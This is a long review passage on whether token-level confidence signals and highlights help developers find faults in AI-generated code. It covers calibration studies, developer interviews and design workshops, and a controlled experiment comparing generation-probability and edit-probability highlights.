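Tests can show that a program is wrong but not which tokens cause the failure. In *Localized Calibrated Uncertainty in Code Language Models*, Gros and Devanbu (2025) label tokens by repairing each faulty program with as few changes as possible and seeing what changed.

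They started with 1,775 Python problems from four collections. HumanEval+ and MBPP+ contain short functions, LiveCodeBench contains harder puzzles, and RepoCod contains functions from popular GitHub projects. GPT-4o and the much smaller Qwen2.5-Coder-7B each wrote one solution per problem, and the researchers ran the solutions against tests the models had not seen. GPT-4o's solutions passed the tests for 46 percent of the problems and Qwen's for 34 percent. On the RepoCod functions, which are closest to real work, the pass rates were only 24 and 16 percent.

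Two stronger models, o4-mini and Claude 4 Sonnet, then tried to repair the programs that failed. They received information that the original model lacked, including details of the failing tests and a correct solution if one existed. Among the repairs that passed every test, the researchers kept the one that changed the fewest lines. If neither model succeeded, the researchers compared the faulty program with the correct solution, or dropped the program if there was no such solution. A token counts as right if the chosen repair leaves it unchanged and inserts nothing directly before it. A line counts as right if all its tokens do.

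One of GPT-4o's faults closely resembles the one in the pass-mark function. The task was to rotate a number's digits to the right by a given number of places, or to reverse them if there were more places than digits. GPT-4o wrote `>=` instead of `>`. Rotating 12 by two places should give 12, but this code reverses the digits and gives 21. The repair changes a single token, so only that token and its line count as wrong.

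Few of the faults are this small. The model-written repairs to GPT-4o's programs changed an average of 7.5 tokens on HumanEval+ and 97 on LiveCodeBench. The LiveCodeBench figure is nearly half the program, and marking that much code gives a reviewer little help in deciding where to start. The data also leave out many of the worst failures, because the researchers had to drop 401 of GPT-4o's 694 failing LiveCodeBench programs.

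### How well the signals find the repaired code

Gros and Devanbu compared four ways to get a confidence for each token and line:

- Generation probability comes straight from the model. For a line, they used its least probable token.
- Multisampling has the model write five more versions with some randomness. A token that survives in three of the five gets a confidence of 0.6. This is a simpler relative of the R-U-SURE method.
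- Verbalised confidence comes from asking the model to rate each line of its finished code between 0 and 1.
- A probe is a small classifier trained on a model's internal states, the lists of numbers that the network computes for each token. GPT-4o's internal states are not public, so a Qwen model with 0.5 or 7 billion parameters processed GPT-4o's code and the probe used Qwen's states.

They scored each method before and after Platt scaling, which replaces a confidence $p$ with $\sigma(wp+\beta)$. Here $\sigma$ is an S-shaped curve between 0 and 1, and $w$ and $\beta$ are fitted to labelled examples. Scaling can correct confidence that is consistently too high, but it can't improve a poor ranking.

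Generation probability performed worst. Its skill on GPT-4o's lines was −0.34 before scaling, which is worse than the lazy forecast. Scaling cut the ECE from 0.29 to 0.01 by giving nearly every line the same confidence, but the skill rose only to 0.03. For single tokens in Qwen's code, the AUC was 0.52, close to guessing.

The other methods did better, though not on the same kinds of code. The table gives Brier skill scores for GPT-4o's lines after scaling. In the columns for single collections, the probe was trained only on the other three collections.

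| | All four together | HumanEval+ | MBPP+ | LiveCodeBench | RepoCod |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Generation probability | 0.03 | 0.01 | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.04 |
| Multisampling | 0.13 | 0.01 | 0.10 | 0.11 | 0.19 |
| Verbalised confidence | 0.17 | 0.36 | 0.21 | 0.16 | 0.03 |
| Probe, 0.5 billion parameters | 0.19 | 0.00 | 0.07 | 0.07 | 0.08 |

Gros and Devanbu note that forecasters in other fields conventionally regard a skill above 0.05 as desirable, so several of these scores are respectable. It is also impressive that a model with half a billion parameters can help find faults in GPT-4o's code when it could solve hardly any of the problems itself. But the probe's pooled score of 0.19 overstates how well it finds faults, because faults are far more common in some collections than in others, and a probe can gain skill just by recognising the kind of program. The published counts imply that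 a tool that gave every token the average for its source collection would reach a token-level skill of about 0.06. The small probe reached 0.14, but on an unfamiliar collection its token-level skill was never above 0.06.

Verbalised confidence did very well on HumanEval+, but that score rests on only 24 faulty programs. On RepoCod the method nearly failed, and multisampling did best. Gros and Devanbu suggest that multisampling works there because the models saw a lot of GitHub code in training, so their samples vary where they are uncertain what belongs in such a project. Anyone building a tool for professional developers should probably give the RepoCod column the most weight.

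The methods also differ in the computation, time and data they need. The model produces generation probabilities as it writes the code, multisampling takes five extra runs, and verbalised confidence is available only after the code is finished. A probe adds little delay but must be trained on repaired programs.

The paper reports AUC but not precision or recall, so it doesn't show how many of the marks a developer sees would be false alarms. Precision can be roughly estimated from AUC using the same normal curves as $d'$. The larger probe's token-level AUC of 0.76 corresponds to a $d'$ of about 1, so a cut-off that caught half the wrong tokens would also mark 16 percent of the right ones. Across the four collections, about 30 percent of GPT-4o's tokens needed repair, which would give a precision of 57 percent. On HumanEval+, only about 2.4 percent needed repair, and precision would be 7 percent,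 or thirteen false alarms for each real fault. As models improve and faults become rarer, a signal has to distinguish wrong tokens from right ones more accurately to keep the same precision.

GPT-4o was already behind the best models when Gros and Devanbu ran the study in 2025. They also had no set of unused programs for a final test, but found that the probe's results did not depend much on its exact settings.

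### What counts as wrong

Some research assumes that models make mistakes where they are uncertain. Zhu, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Uncertainty-Guided Chain-of-Thought for Code Generation with LLMs*, have a model reason through a line of code when its first token is uncertain, and report gains of up to 6.1 percent on difficult Python problems. This supports the assumption only indirectly, because reasoning and comparing several candidates could improve a line even if its first token was fine. Rathnasuriya and Yang conclude that token probabilities predict failure poorly. Much of the disagreement in this literature comes from different definitions of "wrong".

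The effect of the definition of correctness is easiest to see in *Fine-grained Approaches for Confidence Calibration of LLMs in Automated Code Revision* (Lin, Liu and colleagues, 2026), which scored some of the same output in several ways. Fourteen open models, with 7 to 72 billion parameters, revised code to fix 777 ordinary bugs and 1,041 security faults and to address 900 code review comments. A revision could count as right if it matched the human developer's version exactly, if it was closer to that version than the original code was, or, for the security faults, if it cleared an automatic checker's warning without triggering another. For Qwen2.5-72B, 4 percent of the security repairs were right by exact match, 16 percent by closeness and 70 percent by the checker.

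Lin and colleagues wanted one confidence value per revision. They considered averages over all tokens especially unsuitable because most of a revision copies the old code. The lowest token probability in the revision was the best summary overall. On the ordinary bugs, it had an ECE of 0.04 to 0.08 after Platt scaling, and its values fell in five to nine of the ten confidence bins. The averages mostly fell in one to three bins, like the invented tool that always gave 0.80.

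The lowest probability, though, predicted whether a repair would resemble the human version much better than whether it would pass the checker. Comparing the published Brier scores with those of the baseline forecast gives rough skill scores. On the ordinary bugs, judged by exact match, these run from 0.06 to 0.32. On the security faults, they run from about 0.02 to 0.19 when repairs are judged by closeness to the human version. When the same repairs are judged by the checker, no score is above about 0.05, and several are zero or slightly negative. The checker is a lenient test, since a repair may clear a warning and still break something else.

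Calibration was harder for the review comments. With the lowest probability as the confidence score, the ECE stayed at 0.12 or more for most models after ordinary Platt scaling. Lin and colleagues explain that a review comment often allows many good answers, which lowers the probabilities, as it does for variable names. Fitting a separate scaling for each cluster of similar revisions helped, and cut the ECE for CodeLlama-7B from 0.25 to 0.10 when closeness was the criterion. The gain may be somewhat overstated because Lin and colleagues reported the cluster settings that scored best.

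Rathnasuriya and Yang count a program as wrong if it fails its tests. For CodeLlama on BigCodeBench, Platt scaling reduced the Brier score of the average token probability from 0.856 to 0.061. But only 6.5 percent of the programs passed, so a forecast that gives every program a 6.5 percent chance of passing also scores 0.061. The skill over that forecast was 0.001. Across all their models and both benchmarks, the best skill was 0.041. They also tried accepting only the tenth of programs with the highest average probability. On the simple tasks of MBPP+, this raised CodeLlama's pass rate from 46 to 66 percent. On BigCodeBench, none of the top tenth passed for either CodeLlama or Qwen.

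In many of the middle and later layers of both CodeLlama and Qwen, internal states were more spread out for failing programs than for passing ones. This fits the result that probes did better than generation probabilities, although the analysis was exploratory.

Security is a stricter standard than passing ordinary tests, because code can pass them and still be open to attack. In *An Empirical Study of Security Calibration in Large Language Models for Code*, Siddiq, Rahman and Santos (2026) call a program secure only if it passes its functional tests and no test attack succeeds. They had GPT-4o-mini, Gemini-2.0-Flash and Qwen3-Coder-Next each write 12,000 programs for 100 Python tasks prone to known security weaknesses. Between 12 and 15 percent of GPT-4o-mini's programs were secure, depending on how random the sampling was. Confidence based on its token probabilities averaged more than 0.9,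 so the ECE was about 0.80. Dangerous calls are common in the code that models are trained on, so there is little reason to expect a model to give them low probabilities.

Asking GPT-4o-mini for its confidence brought the ECE down to about 0.46. Part of the remaining error arose because the prompt told the model to assume that the program passed its functional tests, while the researchers counted every program that failed them as insecure. Among programs that did pass, the ECE was 0.29. Siddiq and colleagues also report an ECE near zero for a confidence based on repeated samples, but they computed that confidence from the share of samples that passed the tests, and a developer who could run those tests would not need it. On 125 repair tasks in real projects, the error in verbalised confidence was much larger than on the short tasks. The paper's tables disagree on how much larger, but they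 all show an increase for every model.

The definitions and results line up as follows.

| Study | "Wrong" means | Unit | How well low probability predicts it |
|---|---|---|---|
| *AdaDec* | Differs from the reference solution | Token | The higher the entropy, the further down the list the reference token |
| Lin and colleagues | Differs from the human's revision | Revision | Skill of 0.06 to 0.32 on ordinary bugs |
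| Lin and colleagues | Fails the automatic checker | Revision | Skill of about 0.05 at most |
| Rathnasuriya and Yang | Fails tests | Program | Skill of 0.04 at most, with some rankings reversed |
| Siddiq and colleagues | Fails tests or allows an attack | Program | ECE of about 0.80 |
| Gros and Devanbu | Changed by the smallest repair found | Token or line | Token AUC of 0.61 for GPT-4o and 0.52 for Qwen |

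Low probability identifies errors best when an "error" is any difference from what someone else wrote, as one would expect, since models learn to predict text. Suppose the reference solution for the pass-mark function calls its counter `count`. A text comparison would then treat the harmless name `total` as an error and count the low probability on it as a correct warning. A repair would change only the operator, to which the model gave a probability of 0.95. Studies that compare texts therefore overstate how useful low probability would be to someone looking for faults.

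The repair-based definition comes closest to what a reviewer needs, but the same error can be labelled in more than one way. If all scores are whole numbers, a programmer can fix the pass-mark function by changing `>` to `>=` or by comparing with `pass_mark - 1`, and each repair marks a different token as wrong. The labels also miss errors that the tests don't catch, since a program that passes by luck has every token labelled correct. A company could instead count a suggestion as right when developers accept it, but that would measure agreement with the developers' judgement, including their mistakes.

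### Missing code

Errors of omission get a label in the scheme that Gros and Devanbu use, but an odd one. Take this invented function, which crashes if the list is empty:

```
def average(scores):
    return sum(scores) / len(scores)
```

The repair inserts a check before `return`, so `return` counts as wrong, and a tool that marks it gets credit for finding the fault. But the developer sees a mark on a correct token and has to guess that something is missing before it. This mark scores the same as one on a wrong operator, although it is much harder to use.

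Many security faults are of this kind. Siddiq and colleagues divide the weaknesses in their tasks into those fixed by replacing a dangerous call and those fixed by adding a check, such as validating user input. Code with a weakness of the second type may contain no incorrect tokens.

Developers still have to notice and understand a mark that is in the right place. If a tool coloured the `>=` in GPT-4o's digit-rotating function, the developer would still have to reread the task and notice the words "greater than". Someone who thought the colour meant only that the model could have written the code in another style might ignore it.

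## Interviews and design sessions with developers

Researchers have interviewed developers and run design workshops to find out how they read marked tokens, often before a working tool existed. A common method is scenario-based design, in which the researcher describes a task, shows a mock-up of a tool for it and asks people to think aloud about using it.

### How engineers read a marked token

The earliest of these interviews were about translating code. In *Perfection Not Required?*, Weisz, Muller and colleagues (2021) interviewed 11 software engineers at IBM about TransCoder, a 2020 model that translates functions from one programming language to another. *Quality Estimation & Interpretability for Code Translation* (Agarwal, Talamadupula and colleagues, 2020) had already reported some of the same interviews, so the two papers count as one study. The study is now dated, and TransCoder was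 weak even then. In its developers' tests, its top-ranked Python translation of a Java function was correct only 35 percent of the time. None of the 11 engineers had previously come across an AI system that wrote code.

Each engineer saw a Java function and its Python translation in three versions, always in the same order. The first was plain code. The second coloured low-confidence tokens red and showed the model's confidence when the engineer pointed at one. The third offered menus of other translations for some uncertain parts. The translation was real model output and contained two faults, a logic error in a loop and an extra space in an error message. The researchers told the engineers that an AI system had produced the code and that it might be imperfect, but not what kind of system it was.

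Many of the red marks made no sense to the engineers. One asked why the model had low confidence in a left bracket after `return` and in a double quotation mark. Another asked why so many comments were marked. But the engineers also liked the marks. One thought of them as a checklist for reviewing the translation, another wanted to switch off each mark after checking it, and several said the marks would show them where to look for errors.

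Both reactions make sense, because the engineers praised the idea of marks but were puzzled by particular ones. Much of the praise was for marks that would show where errors were more likely. The engineer who complained about the comments also said that marks would show people where to look in a large codebase.

The engineers were puzzled partly because many of them assumed that the translator followed fixed rules, and a rule-based translator would not be uncertain about a bracket. For TransCoder, a bracket can be one of several good options, much like a variable name. After `return`, for example, it could write a left bracket to start a list or the name of a variable that already holds the list. Comments can be worded in even more ways. Weisz and colleagues report that engineers who understood that the model was probabilistic were less confused by the odd marks.

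Even when developers understand the marks, the marks may not point to errors. Agarwal and colleagues had TransCoder translate 400 Java programs and ran the results through Pylint, which checks code for likely errors and style violations without running it. They calculated the model's uncertainty about each line in two ways, then correlated each measure with the presence of each of 20 common Pylint messages. The largest of the 40 correlations was 0.11, where 1 would be a perfect correlation. This is a rough test, because many of the messages concern style and Pylint would miss many logic errors like the one in the loop. Still, it suggests that the engineers were right to be suspicious.

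A confidence score for a whole suggestion can be just as hard to interpret. Wang, Cheng and colleagues (2024), in *Investigating and Designing for Trust in AI-powered Code Generation Tools*, showed 12 developers animated mock-ups of additions to Copilot, including highlights on low-confidence tokens, a score for each suggestion, and an indicator of how familiar the model was with the kind of code in the file. One developer said that the token highlights would show which parts of the logic to check more closely. The same developer had little use for the overall score, because a suggestion with 20 percent confidence would still save time if it needed only five lines changed. A single score can't show both how likely a suggestion is to contain a fault and how much work the repair would take, while token highlights at least suggest where that work might be.

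### Reasons and alternatives

The IBM engineers wanted to know why the model was unsure, although several had said they didn't care how the translator worked. One suggested a link next to a score of 42 percent to explain the score. The engineers planned to accept or reject the translator's code as they would a colleague's, by reviewing and testing it. But they couldn't learn from tests why a particular token was red, or what to look for when reviewing the code.

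The menus of alternatives partly explained the marks. Six of the 11 engineers at first doubted the marks' accuracy or value. After opening the menus, engineers began to see that the marks showed where the model had several possible translations. Two engineers also found the logic error while comparing alternatives. One noticed that the statement `d[i] = i` was wrong and that the alternative was correct.

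This is one of the few times in these studies that people used a display instead of only commenting on it. The result is encouraging, but everyone saw the alternatives last, after two earlier versions of the same translation. The extra reading time might have exposed the error anyway, and there was no comparison group to rule this out. The menus also depend on the model having a correct version to offer. For TransCoder, a correct translation was among the 25 best candidates in 69 percent of tests, nearly twice as often as it was the first choice, but a developer would still have to recognise it. In the pass-mark function, a menu on `>` would offer the correct `>=`, but `>` has a probability of 0.95, so no mark would prompt a developer to open the menu.

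*Investigating Explainability of Generative AI for Code through Scenario-based Design* (Sun, Agarwal and colleagues, 2022) reports similar requests from a larger group. The study held nine online workshops with 43 employees of an international technology company. Seventeen were software engineers, most of the others were researchers, data scientists or software architects, and all but three had worked with AI. Three workshops covered code translation and used TransCoder. The other six covered completing code and generating it from plain-language requests, and used an early version of Copilot. This study is also dated, although it used real generated code.

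The participants saw a wavy underline beneath any line in which the model had low confidence. They thought that it would draw their attention to weak code, but that it wasn't enough by itself. They wanted to know why the model was uncertain and had several ideas about what the answer could look like:

- the other versions that the model had considered
- the goal that the model was pursuing with the line
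- the parts of the input, the earlier code or the training data that contributed to the uncertainty.

One participant said that a reminder of the request behind the line might be enough, since the person who wrote the request knows what it means. This would combine a confidence signal, which picks out the line, with an attribution, which gives the developer something to check it against. In the pass-mark function, a mark on the comparison would appear with the words "at least", which the developer needs to see. The earlier problems remain, since the model's confidence in the operator has to be low and the attribution has to find the right words.

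Some participants asked whether the uncertainty was about the code's correctness, its speed or something else, which a generation probability doesn't show. Others wanted to run the marked lines separately and see the output, or wanted the tool to prompt them to choose which of two meanings they had intended. Either would give the developer new evidence about the code, whereas an explanation based on the model's internal workings might not.

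At the start of each workshop, before participants had been shown any marks, Sun and colleagues asked them to write down everything they would want to know about the AI. The most common questions, at about 16 percent, were about what kind of input it could take. Questions about why it had produced a particular output ranked seventh out of 11 categories, behind questions about its input, output, general workings and performance, and about how to get better results or control it. Much of the demand for explanations of marks seems to arise only once developers see the marks, so designers who add confidence signals to an editor will probably have to explain them.

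The most recent evidence comes from *Bug Detective and Quality Coach* (Buono, Cerullo and colleagues, 2025), which reports on six workshops about tools that detect bugs and rate code readability. The paper describes its 58 participants as developers, but 40 were students and 18 were professionals. They discussed imagined situations and sketched ideas on paper without seeing any model's output. The researchers drew prototypes only after the workshops.

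All six groups wanted a bug alert to show how serious the problem was and exactly where it was. Five wanted its cause, four wanted a suggested fix, and three wanted to know where the alert came from and how confident the tool was. These reasons differ in kind from those in the earlier studies. Asking for a cause makes sense when a tool reports a bug, but developers who expect a diagnosis from a low generation probability will be disappointed, because a low probability is not a report that something is wrong.

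The workshop questions contained examples, which may have influenced the counts. When the researchers asked what an explanation should cover, they mentioned the underlying cause, the potential impact and suggested fixes, and these were among the main things the groups then asked for. When they asked about visual design, they mentioned colour coding, icons and animation. Six groups chose colour, five chose icons and three chose animation or something like it. The counts are also by group, so one talkative participant may have been enough to add an idea to the list. Buono and colleagues acknowledge this risk and gave people time to think alone before each discussion.

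### A display of attention over the input

Sun and colleagues also showed their participants a mock-up of a simple attribution. When the user selects a piece of generated code, the tool shades the earlier text that the model attended to, with a stronger yellow for larger attention weights. The shading in the translation example used the model's actual weights.

Participants generally thought the display would help them understand the model and write better requests. One said it would train them to use the AI better. Another said that if the output had a problem, they could change the shaded part of the input and see whether the result improved. The same person suspected that the display, combined with records of how people corrected the code, might be more useful to the model's developers. Participants also proposed improvements, such as being able to select a whole line or function at once.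 Some wanted a written explanation next to the colours.

The plan to edit the shaded words only works if the shading shows what influenced the output, and the experiments by Dangal and Shakya suggest that attention weights may not show this. The workshops could not expose the problem because the mock-up was a picture, so participants could not change a shaded word and find that the code stayed the same. They were therefore judging whether the display was plausible, and a plausible but unfaithful display would probably have pleased them just as much.

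### How many marks, and when they appear

Before making their mock-ups, Wang and colleagues interviewed 17 other developers at a large technology company in July and August 2022. At the time, Copilot ran on OpenAI's Codex model and had no chat feature, so the details are dated. For a week before the interview, the participants noted moments when Copilot pleased, disappointed or surprised them. Because their accounts describe real experiences at work, they are more reliable than reactions to an imagined tool.

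Many of the complaints were about interruptions. One developer found that suggestions cluttered the screen when they already knew what to write, and another disliked getting suggestions before they had finished defining a method. Highlights would add more to the screen, but the interviews also show why a developer might put up with them. One participant had spent half an hour looking for an extra bracket in a long suggestion. A red mark on the bracket, which seemed pointless to the IBM engineers, would have helped that participant, provided that the model had low confidence in it.

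One developer said that it took three good recommendations to build trust and one bad one to lose it. After some unhelpful multi-line suggestions, this developer decided to stop reading any multi-line suggestions. If developers treat marks the same way, a few early false alarms could make them ignore later marks that are correct. No one in these studies used marks for long enough to show whether this happens.

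The studies differ on how much a tool should show. The engineer who asked about the comments thought there were too many marks, and the groups in the workshops by Buono and colleagues wanted short alerts that they could mute or turn off permanently by type. Participants in the workshops by Sun and colleagues mostly asked for more information, such as percentages or green, yellow and red zones. But the person who suggested the zones wanted to know which problem to fix first, and they could also learn that from a short list of the worst lines. Vasconcelos and colleagues collected reactions to alternative highlight designs from 30 programmers, who had the advantage of having worked with highlighted code.

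Graded colours also need a signal that varies from line to line. The scaled generation probabilities from Gros and Devanbu would have given almost all of the code the same colour.

Developers in the 2025 workshops asked most clearly for control over timing. All six groups wanted to be able to start a bug check themselves and to keep explanations hidden until they asked for them, though four would make an exception to the hiding for critical bugs. Five groups also wanted immediate alerts for syntax errors and obviously critical faults, and four liked waiting for a natural pause, such as saving the file or running the tests. These requests are compatible if the tool can distinguish serious problems from minor ones.

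A tool that relies on generation probability can't do that. In the pass-mark function, it would interrupt the developer over the harmless variable name. If the tool shows marks only on request, developers are most likely to ask for them when they already suspect a fault, but the marks would be most useful to someone who thinks the code is fine.

Settings can also become a burden. The mock-ups by Wang and colleagues included a panel for choosing the timing, length and type of suggestions, and sliders for choosing which code the model should take into account. Participants liked being able to set limits, and one said that a tool keeping to those limits was the core of building trust. Another doubted that the sliders would be worth the time. Several wanted to see what a setting would do before they changed it, and one suggested presets for people new to the options.

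### What people predict and what they do

The studies asked people to react to very different things, as the table shows.

| Study | Participants | What they responded to | Model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weisz and colleagues | 11 engineers | A partly working prototype with one real translation | TransCoder, 2020 |
| Sun and colleagues | 43 employees in technical jobs | Pictures of a tool, with real generated code | TransCoder and early Copilot |
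| Wang and colleagues, interviews | 17 developers | Their own recent work with Copilot | Copilot, mid-2022 |
| Wang and colleagues, mock-ups | 12 other developers | Animated slides with placeholder code | None |
| Buono and colleagues | 40 students and 18 professionals | Imagined situations | None |

Developers who praised the marks were mostly predicting how well they would work. Wang and colleagues told the 12 developers that the code on the slides was only a placeholder and asked them to imagine using the designs in their daily work. The developers could say whether they liked an idea, but they couldn't know whether they would still check the marked tokens after a month of false alarms, or start to skip the lines without marks. One of the 12 raised a similar worry, that people who saw the indicators might accept a suggestion without thinking or reject a perfectly good one. Asking more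 people for their opinions would not settle whether this happens. A survey on reliability indicators reached 153 developers, but it also collected only what they said. Wang and colleagues call for controlled experiments with working prototypes.

The IBM engineers may also have been somewhat polite in their answers. They gave their views on the prototype to researchers from their own company, at least three of whom attended every interview.

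The engineers' confusion is better evidence than their praise. The confusion happened during the sessions, such as when an engineer asked why a bracket was red, while the praise was a prediction about the tool's usefulness. Eleven people are too few to show how common such misunderstandings are, but they are enough to show that designers can't rely on colour alone to explain a tool's highlighting.

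Some of that confusion may have faded since 2020, because programmers who use an AI assistant every day are less likely to think that it follows fixed rules. The enthusiasm may have faded too. The IBM engineers were judging a translator whose first attempt was wrong more often than right. Newer models make fewer mistakes, so the same signals would give more false alarms for each real fault.

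## Controlled experiments on highlighted tokens in generated code

Unlike interviews, experiments can show whether programmers work better with highlighted tokens, but few researchers have run them. *Better Together?* (Weisz, Muller and colleagues, 2022) found that 32 software engineers made fewer errors in translating Java to Python with TransCoder's translations than without them. That experiment tested AI translations as a whole and did not measure the effect of highlighting individual tokens.

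The main experiment on highlighted tokens is still the one by Vasconcelos and colleagues, published as a preprint in 2023 and later in *ACM Transactions on Computer-Human Interaction*. Thirty programmers each repaired three pieces of faulty AI-generated code. One piece had no highlights, one had highlights on tokens with a low generation probability, and one had highlights on tokens with a high edit probability.

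### The puzzles and their faults

All 30 participants worked for one large technology company in the United States and had some experience with Python. Half had used it for more than five years, and four had used it for less than a year. Sixteen had never used an AI code completion tool, but such tools have become much more common since the study.

The three puzzles came from the easy level of LeetCode, a website where programmers practise for job interviews. The researchers used one Codex completion per puzzle, all from June 2022, so that all participants would face the same faults.

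- Ugly Number asks whether a number has no prime factors other than 2, 3 and 5. Codex had the right idea but used syntax that Python doesn't have, such as the keyword `end` and `true` and `false` without capitals. The result looks like Ruby, another programming language. The function also had the wrong name and a block of unnecessary code.
- Base 7 asks for a number written in base 7. The code ran, but it added an extra 0 to every answer.
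- Most Common Word asks for the most frequent word in a text, ignoring a list of banned words. The code used `List` without importing it, and it called a function named `fromkeys` as if that would change existing data, when in fact the function returns new data.

Participants could run their code at any time, along with a set of unit tests, which are small automatic checks of a program's output. They could therefore learn that the code was wrong without any highlights, but the highlights could show them where to look.

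Each person used each kind of display once. The researchers randomised the order of the puzzles and which display went with which puzzle. By chance, 11 people got Ugly Number with edit highlights and 8 got it with generation-probability highlights. Ugly Number needed the most repair, so the raw averages make the edit highlights look slightly worse than they should. The statistical analysis allowed for differences between puzzles and between people.

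### How the researchers chose the tokens to mark

The edit probabilities came from repairs by nine other programmers from the same company. The researchers call the result an edit model, but it is a table of what each programmer changed. The nine programmers also had the unit tests, so they knew which outputs were wrong when they made their edits.

A token got an edit highlight if at least four of the six programmers who worked on a puzzle had changed or removed it. Requiring only three would have changed the highlighting of only one token across the three puzzles.

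To highlight a similar amount of code using generation probability, the researchers marked every token with a probability below 0.694. A software bug left two tokens below this cut-off unmarked and marked three above it, but four of these five had probabilities within 0.007 of the cut-off.

The two methods marked very different parts of the code.

| | Low generation probability | High edit probability |
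|---|---|---|
| Ugly Number | Correct tokens such as `def`; not `end`, `true`, `false` or the wrong function name | All of those errors and the unnecessary block |
| Base 7 | Correct tokens such as `class`, `if`, `else` and `return` | Only the extra `0` |
| Most Common Word | A comment, correct code that sets up a list, and the faulty `fromkeys` | Only `List` and `fromkeys` |

Low-probability tokens tended to come at the start or end of a class, a loop, a returned value or a similar piece of code. Others were comparison operators or new variable names, like the harmless `total` in the pass-mark function.

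The edit highlights, in contrast, came close to giving programmers the solutions. In Base 7, deleting the one highlighted character was enough to make the code pass every test. In Most Common Word, correcting the two highlighted tokens was the smallest possible repair.

### Speed, tests passed and effort

The table gives the average for each display, and the last column gives the p-value for any difference among the displays. Token survival rate is the share of suggested tokens that the participant had not edited, deleted or commented out by the end.

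| | No highlights | Low generation probability | High edit probability | p |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Time (minutes, at most 10) | 9.28 | 9.58 | 8.61 | 0.002 |
| Unit tests passed | 38.3% | 30.0% | 50.0% | 0.145 |
| Characters added | 148.9 | 122.4 | 92.2 | 0.009 |
| Token survival rate | 79.3% | 79.8% | 75.3% | 0.164 |
| Workload (0–100) | 49.5 | 46.4 | 43.5 | 0.228 |
| Usefulness of the code (1–7) | 4.13 | 4.27 | 4.31 | 0.679 |
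| Usefulness of the highlights (1–7) | – | 2.93 | 3.92 | < 0.001 |

People worked about a minute faster with edit highlights than with generation-probability highlights, a well-supported difference (p = 0.003). They were only about 40 seconds faster than with plain code, and the evidence for that difference is weaker (p = 0.066). The paper's abstract reports faster completion with edit highlights without specifying the comparison, but a developer deciding whether to turn highlights on needs the comparison with plain code. Edit highlights had the shorter average time in all three puzzles, which is somewhat reassuring.

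Many people ran into the ten-minute limit, so completion rates are easier to compare. Thirty percent finished with plain code, 30 percent with generation-probability highlights and 56 percent with edit highlights.

The number of tests people passed mostly depended on whether they finished. Everyone who finished Base 7 or Most Common Word in time passed all the tests. Ugly Number was an exception. People who finished it early passed an average of 100 percent of the tests with plain code, 50 percent with edit highlights and 33 percent with generation-probability highlights. Some people evidently handed in code they could have known was wrong. But at most 11 people did this puzzle with each display, so the pattern could easily be chance.

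Participants also typed less with edit highlights, adding 92 characters on average compared with 149 with plain code (p = 0.010). The conditions ranked in the same order by keystrokes. Participants with edit highlights may have patched the suggestion instead of rewriting parts of it. Vasconcelos and colleagues acknowledge that less typing is only an advantage if the code still works. They find it somewhat reassuring that participants with edit highlights passed the most tests in every puzzle, although the difference was not significant.

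Because the researchers tested nine hypotheses, a strict correction divides the usual significance threshold of 0.05 by nine, lowering it to 0.0056. The result for time meets this threshold, but the result for characters added does not. The time result comes mainly from the difference between the two kinds of highlights. The experiment therefore shows fairly convincingly that edit highlights were better than generation-probability highlights, but only suggests that they were better than no highlights.

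Programmers were slightly slower with generation-probability highlights than with plain code, and their code passed slightly fewer tests, but neither difference was significant. With 30 participants, the study had too little statistical power to rule out a modest benefit, though the speed and correctness results show no sign of one.

### Choosing the right tokens and marking them

When edit highlights were on the screen, programmers kept 35.3 percent of the highlighted tokens and 87.1 percent of the others. The researchers had chosen to highlight tokens that programmers tend to change, so this gap does not show that the highlights had any effect. Testing for an effect requires comparing the highlighted tokens with the same tokens in sessions without highlights.

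| Survival rate | Without highlights | With highlights |
|---|---|---|
| Tokens chosen by edit probability | 53.5% | 35.3% |
| Tokens chosen by generation probability | 76.8% | 73.9% |

The first column shows how well each method predicted which tokens people would change. Without highlights, people changed 46.5 percent of the tokens that the edit model would have marked, but 23.2 percent of the low-probability tokens, which is hardly more than the 20.7 percent of tokens they changed overall. Low generation probability was therefore a poor guide to what people would change.

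The difference between the columns is the effect of highlighting, which raised the share of the edit model's tokens that people changed by about 18 percentage points and the share of low-probability tokens by about 3. People seem not to have edited code just because it was highlighted. They probably looked at a highlighted low-probability token, saw nothing wrong with it and moved on. The generation-probability display therefore served partly as an uninformative comparison, though its highlights were not random, since they included the `fromkeys` error.

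These comparisons were exploratory, and the researchers did not test them for significance. At least four of the six earlier programmers had edited each token in the first row, so one would expect participants with plain code to leave no more than about a third of those tokens unchanged, yet they left more than half. Vasconcelos and colleagues attribute this to the small number of earlier programmers and perhaps to the time limit. With more time, some participants with plain code would presumably have edited those tokens too. The highlights may therefore have led people to make edits sooner that they would have made anyway, which is still useful to a busy programmer.

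One more result from this analysis looks worrying at first. Tokens without a highlight survived more often when edit highlights were on the screen than tokens did in plain code (87.1 against 79.3 percent, p < 0.001). This could mean that highlights lead people to neglect the rest of the code. But the figure for plain code includes the faulty tokens that the edit model would have marked, and people changed many of those. The published rates allow a rough correction. If $m$ is the share of tokens with an edit highlight, then

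$$0.353\,m + 0.871\,(1-m) = 0.753,$$

so $m$ is about 0.23. Taking the same tokens out of the plain-code figure leaves

$$\frac{0.793 - 0.23 \times 0.535}{1 - 0.23} \approx 0.87.$$

On this estimate, people with edit highlights changed the rest of the code about as often as people without them. That doesn't prove that they read it as carefully.

### Why the edit highlights are a best case

The edit model came from repairs to the same code used in the experiment, so Vasconcelos and colleagues call their setup a best case. They did not know whether highlights would have any effect, so they wanted to test good highlights before anyone built a general model.

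That order was sensible, but it limits the conclusion. The experiment suggests that highlights help if they fall on the tokens that need changing. It does not show that a tool can find those tokens in unfamiliar code. Methods such as repeated sampling and probes have since done better than generation probability at finding such tokens, although those tests had no participants.

The researchers hope to train a general edit model on the logs that assistants such as Copilot already keep, but those logs mix corrections with matters of taste. Programmers replace wrong operators, but they also rename variables because they prefer other names, and a model trained on both kinds of edit would mark both. More seriously, people can't edit mistakes they don't notice. If most programmers overlooked the `>` in the pass-mark function, a model trained on their edits would leave it unmarked. The model would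 then be least useful for the faults that are hardest to see, where developers most need help.

In the Base 7 example, deleting the highlighted `0` was enough to pass the tests, but the code still failed on an edge case (an unusual input, such as zero) that the tests did not cover. Missing code caused this failure, so there was no token to highlight.

| Base 7 | No highlights | Low generation probability | High edit probability |
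|---|---|---|---|
| Participants who missed the edge case | 2 of 11 | 3 of 10 | 3 of 9 |
| Their average time (minutes) | 7.53 | 9.05 | 6.84 |

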